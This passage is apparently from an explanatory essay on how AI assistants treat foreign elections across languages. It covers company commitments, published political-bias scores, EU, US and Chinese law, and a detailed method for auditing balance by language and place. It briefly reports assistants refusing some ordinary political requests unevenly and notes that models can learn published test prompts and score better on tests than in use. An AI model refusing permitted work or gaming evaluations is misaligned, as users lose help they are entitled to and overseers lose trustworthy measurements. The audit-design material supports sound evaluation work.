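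These distinctions let the standards work together to some extent. The facts would be the same in every language, while the explanation would depend on what the reader already knows. The assistant would measure balance mainly against the parties of the subject country and disclose disagreements that affect the answer. Companies would still have to make choices that some users will reject, such as deciding which facts are important enough to include everywhere and when a party has placed itself outside the range that deserves equal treatment. A Brazilian supporter of the Renewal Party and a German critic may never agree on whether the party deserves equal treatment, even after reading the same accurate answer.

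## What companies and governments now require, and how it can be checked

OpenAI has publicly adopted something close to the same-substance standard. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how the company adapts ChatGPT to individual countries, starting with a pilot for students in Estonia. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It will also flag anything it adds.

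In the invented Brazilian election, suppose a fourth country bans reports about the Renewal Party leader's court case. ChatGPT's users there would learn that an answer left out information about a court case because of local law, and they could look for it elsewhere. People who read only that country's newspapers would not learn that anything was missing.

The promise covers only changes that OpenAI makes on purpose for a particular country. If a model describes a president more favorably in Turkish than in English because it learned from official Turkish text, the user gets no notice. The promise also covers only OpenAI's consumer products. Companies that build assistants on its models can give those assistants a political viewpoint, and users may not know.

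### What else developers have promised

Unintended differences between languages fall under the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to describe significant viewpoints fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It counted omitting viewpoints or refusing to discuss a controversial subject as steering the user. But it did not specify whose acceptance matters. The Renewal Party's views are mainstream in Brazil and marginal in the European press, so a model could follow the rule and present them as either.

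OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and finds no change to the "red-line principles", which include the commitment on localization. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. ChatGPT may therefore choose between two Brazilian candidates if a user presses it to, and its choice could differ between Hindi and Turkish.

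The Spec is a goal that current models don't fully meet. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it is up to three months ahead of them, and listed reasons for the gap. For example, a model can behave well in training and then differently in situations that training didn't cover, which could easily include political questions in a language with little text. OpenAI also promised never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity on purpose. At the same time, it released a set of tests, which Guo and Wolfe present in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec.

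OpenAI has a separate test for political bias. The kinds of bias it measures include presenting only one of several legitimate viewpoints without being asked to, and refusing a political question without a valid reason. The test covered conversations in American English when OpenAI published it in October 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports six models' scores on its paired-prompt test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics.

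| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic acknowledges that the test focused on US politics and did not assess how models handle politics elsewhere. The test also looked at single answers, not longer conversations. The comparison between companies is rough because the researchers ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without, and they had found that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

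Newer Claude models have scored slightly higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site could not find the number of pairs, the judge or the margin of error behind the 99%. Anthropic does not appear to have published any of these scores by language.

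The April update also reports how often Claude searches the web when asked about elections. Opus 4.7 did so for 92% of more than 600 questions about the US midterms, and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Anthropic says it tested this for elections around the world, but it gives figures only for the American one. It also planned a banner directing people to reliable voting information for Brazil's elections. Another 600 prompts tested whether Claude refuses to help with abuses such as election misinformation while still helping with legitimate campaign work. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. This test doesn't measure whether a model describes one party more kindly than another.

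Other developers have published less. Under Google's guidelines, the Gemini app should give a balanced presentation of several views on contested political topics, unless the user wants a particular one. In 2024, Google also began restricting Gemini's answers about elections. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, which in 2025 instructed the model to look for sources from all sides of a controversial question. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model should be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue and reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% with the previous model to under 2%. Seven months later, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 9% for Llama 4, the highest of the six models it tested. The companies used different prompts, so both figures may be correct, but neither shows how the model treats a party in Brazil.

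Mistral in France and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China do not appear to have published scores for political balance, and no developer appears to publish them by language. Researchers also know little about how political bias varies between languages, as Lim and Röttger (2026) note in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, which tested models in two languages on issues concerning the United States and China.

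### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to a legal duty on elections and language. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the risks they create, including harm to elections and public debate. Article 34 requires them to take regional and linguistic aspects into account. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data. These duties apply to Google Search and Bing, including the AI summaries in their results. It has been less clear whether they apply to standalone assistants. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission began to consider whether to apply them to ChatGPT's search feature.

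The Act concerns risks within the EU. A regulator might have grounds to act if Germans received a distorted account of a Polish election, but it would be much harder to show harm to elections or public debate in the EU if a Turkish speaker in Berlin received a distorted account of a Brazilian one. The Act also doesn't require the same answer in every language. A company has to consider linguistic differences but can decide, subject to audit, what to do about them.

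The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election or how people vote. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight, although the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these requirements. Companies don't offer general assistants for this purpose, so the rules probably don't apply to most questions about a foreign party, even if some users want voting advice.

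Another part of the AI Act could help outsiders trace whose account an assistant has learned. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template asks for the web domains that supplied the most text. This list could show that a developer copied a state news agency's website. But it would miss most of the official Chinese text that Waight and colleagues traced, because that text came from other sites that had copied it.

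On October 21, 2025, eight days before a Dutch parliamentary election, the Dutch data protection authority warned people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote. It had tested four chatbots and found that in 56% of cases they recommended one of the same two parties, the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA. The authority also urged companies to stop people from using their chatbots for this, but the warning did not ban anything. The findings concern voters' own national election, not foreign ones.

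Extending that approach to foreign elections would create a problem. An assistant can easily avoid giving voting advice by refusing to discuss parties, but the shopkeeper in Delhi doesn't want advice and can't vote in Brazil. A rule against recommendations would have to let assistants describe what the candidates propose.

The main US federal measure on political balance in AI applies to government purchases. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas", and that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat. It directs developers not to deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Neutrality under the order therefore depends on the developer's intention, a test Patten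 considers too weak. The order sets no standard for other languages and doesn't cover the consumer assistant that the teacher in Ankara uses, though it could affect that assistant if the company trains one model for all its customers.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity or incites people to overthrow the political system. A 2024 technical document says how companies should test for compliance. They need a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

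These rules affect answers about at least one election outside the government's control, Taiwan's presidential election. A Chinese service that described it as a vote in an independent country would risk breaking the rule on national unity. The measures don't apply to services offered only abroad, but if a developer trains one model for both markets, the restrictions may also affect its answers abroad. That could help explain why DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the questions in the rerun of Waight and colleagues' audit, although the audit can't show the cause.

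### Choosing elections, languages and places

The companies' commitments are specific enough to test. An auditor who tested only famous elections would overestimate how well assistants do, because those elections have the most coverage in every language. The sample should also include a parliamentary election in a small country, a regional vote such as a Brazilian governor's race, and an election in a country where the government controls the press.

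The languages should include English, the languages of the countries holding the elections, some languages with little text, and some, such as Serbian or Khmer, in which state-controlled outlets supply an unusually large part of the web text. Every question about every election should appear in every language. Otherwise language and country change together, as they did in the BBC test. Four elections in eight languages make 32 combinations.

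To test OpenAI's promise on localization, the auditor would ask the same questions in the same language from different places, for example in Turkish from Ankara and from Berlin. If the Ankara answers repeatedly left out an important fact that the Berlin answers included, without a notice that something had been omitted for legal reasons, this would be a possible breach. The auditor would then compare the pages the assistant cited in each place, since the search engine might have caused the difference.

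Anthropic publishes its prompts so that others can repeat its test, but models may then learn them in training and do better on the test than in real conversations. An auditor could instead announce the method in advance, keep the questions and some of the elections secret, and publish everything once the test is over.

### Writing the questions

Questions machine-translated from English can create differences that users would never meet, as may have happened in *Clash of Languages*. A better method is to write a short description of each question, such as "asks what the party would do about pensions", and have native speakers phrase the question as they would to an assistant. Another speaker then translates their wording back without seeing the description, which exposes questions that have become harder or more loaded in one language.

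Native speakers also make realistic mistakes, such as misspelling a foreign candidate's name, using an old party name or asking about a rumor from their own country's press. Assistants tend to do much worse on questions with such mistakes, and a test made up of perfectly formed questions misses this.

The mix of questions in a test should resemble what people ask. The best figures come from Americans asking about their own elections. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were specifically about elections or voting, while only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that the share about elections rose to more than 5% on Election Day. People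 were much more likely to ask Claude to help them decide in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races.

An audit should therefore consist mostly of neutral questions about candidates and parties, with a smaller number of requests for one side's arguments. The American pattern also suggests that people rely on an assistant more when they know little about a race. If this holds for elections abroad, the audit should include requests to pick the better candidate, even from people who can't vote there.

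### Wording and repetition

Since the wording of a request caused most of the variation in the tests of neutral text, asking one version of a question many times gives a misleadingly precise result. Suppose the auditor rates how favorably answers describe a candidate on a scale from 1 to 5. If W is the variance between wordings and R is the variance between repeated answers to the same wording, then with k wordings and r repeats of each:

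standard error = √(W / k + R / (k × r))

The standard error shows how far the average is likely to be from the result the auditor would get with unlimited wordings and repeats. The table uses invented values of 0.64 for W and 0.16 for R. Each row represents 30 answers.

| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 30 repeats | 0.80 |
| 10 wordings, 3 repeats each | 0.26 |
| 30 wordings, 1 repeat each | 0.16 |

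All three designs cost the same, but the last is five times as precise as the first. With only one wording, a one-point difference between Turkish and Hindi could easily come from how the question was phrased.

Some repetition is still useful because a model can respond differently to the same request each time. The Stochastic Parrot found that GPT-6 Luna declined to write a "Republican neighbor" email in seven of ten tries and the Democratic version in one of ten. If those rates are right, an auditor who tried each request once would have about a one-in-three chance of getting the same outcome for both and missing the difference.

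### Testing the products people use

Researchers often send questions to a model through a programming interface, which is cheaper and easier to automate than using an app. But this can leave out the app's system prompt, web search and company filters. Researchers who test only the bare model may therefore find a fault that users never see or miss one that the filters introduced. OpenAI's commitments apply to ChatGPT itself, so such a test wouldn't settle whether the company has kept them.

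The auditor would use new accounts, with phones or browsers set to the local language and internet connections in the asker's country. Testing the free version matters most for measuring inequality, because weaker models had larger gaps between languages. A second group of accounts could have memory switched on and a history of ordinary conversations, to test whether the assistant changes its description of a party based on the information it has stored about the user. Each record should include the date, the place, the model name shown to the user, the full answer and the pages cited. The auditor might detect a hidden change of search engine from the citations, like the one that misled Gazzetta's researchers.

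Testing products is slow, and companies may forbid automated use of their apps or change a model halfway through the test. Asking the questions in all languages on the same days keeps a model update from being mistaken for a difference between languages. Running a smaller set of questions through the programming interface at the same time would help show whether a difference comes from the model or from the product around it.

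### Checking the judges

An audit with thousands of answers needs language models as judges, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Judges can also apply the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The judges disagreed most about Llama 4.

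A judge that works less well in one language can make a model look more biased in that language than it is. Suppose a model treats 5% of pairs unevenly in both English and Hindi. The judge correctly flags all of these, but also wrongly flags 2% of the even pairs in English and 12% in Hindi. The measured rate of uneven pairs will then be 5 + 0.02 × 95 = 6.9% in English and 5 + 0.12 × 95 = 16.4% in Hindi, a 9.5-point gap caused entirely by the judge's errors.

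To catch this, people should rate a random sample of answers in every language, and the auditor should publish how often they agree with the judge in each. Some raters need to be native speakers, who notice when a word sounds more hostile than its dictionary translation. Others should be supporters of the rival parties in the country holding the election, who will recognize a distorted description of their own side and can work from translations. Translation also hides which language an answer came from, as it did for Waight and colleagues' research assistants. But it can soften or sharpen an answer, so the auditor should report ratings of the original and the translation side by side.

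### Reporting results by language

An average score can hide a failure in one language. An assistant that scores 98% in nine languages and 60% in a tenth averages 94.2%, close to the scores Anthropic published for its models in 2025. The auditor should report a score and margin of error for each combination of language and election, and identify the worst one. Refusals, factual errors, missing facts and uneven treatment need separate figures, since a model that refuses most questions in one language may look balanced on the few it answers.

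Small samples make such a breakdown meaningless. The Stochastic Parrot used only 36 pairs, and its margins, from 82% to 100%, were too wide to distinguish an excellent model from a mediocre one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% in English to 90% in Hindi, an auditor needs about 430 pairs in each language. Testing one assistant in eight languages would take about 6,900 answers, and comparing individual elections would take more.

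Eight languages also allow 28 pairwise comparisons. If the auditor used the usual 5% threshold for each, one or two would be expected to look significant by chance. The auditor can avoid this by naming the main comparisons in advance, such as each language against English, and using a stricter threshold for the rest. Deciding beforehand how large a gap counts as a failure also helps, because otherwise the company can cite a three-point difference as proof of success while its critics cite it as proof of bias.

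Companies replace their models every few months, so a single audit soon describes a model that is no longer available. Repeating the audit after each major release, with some questions unchanged and some new, would show whether answers in a language that did badly are catching up with the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 already compares that model's political even-handedness with its predecessor's, and developers could publish the same comparison for each language.
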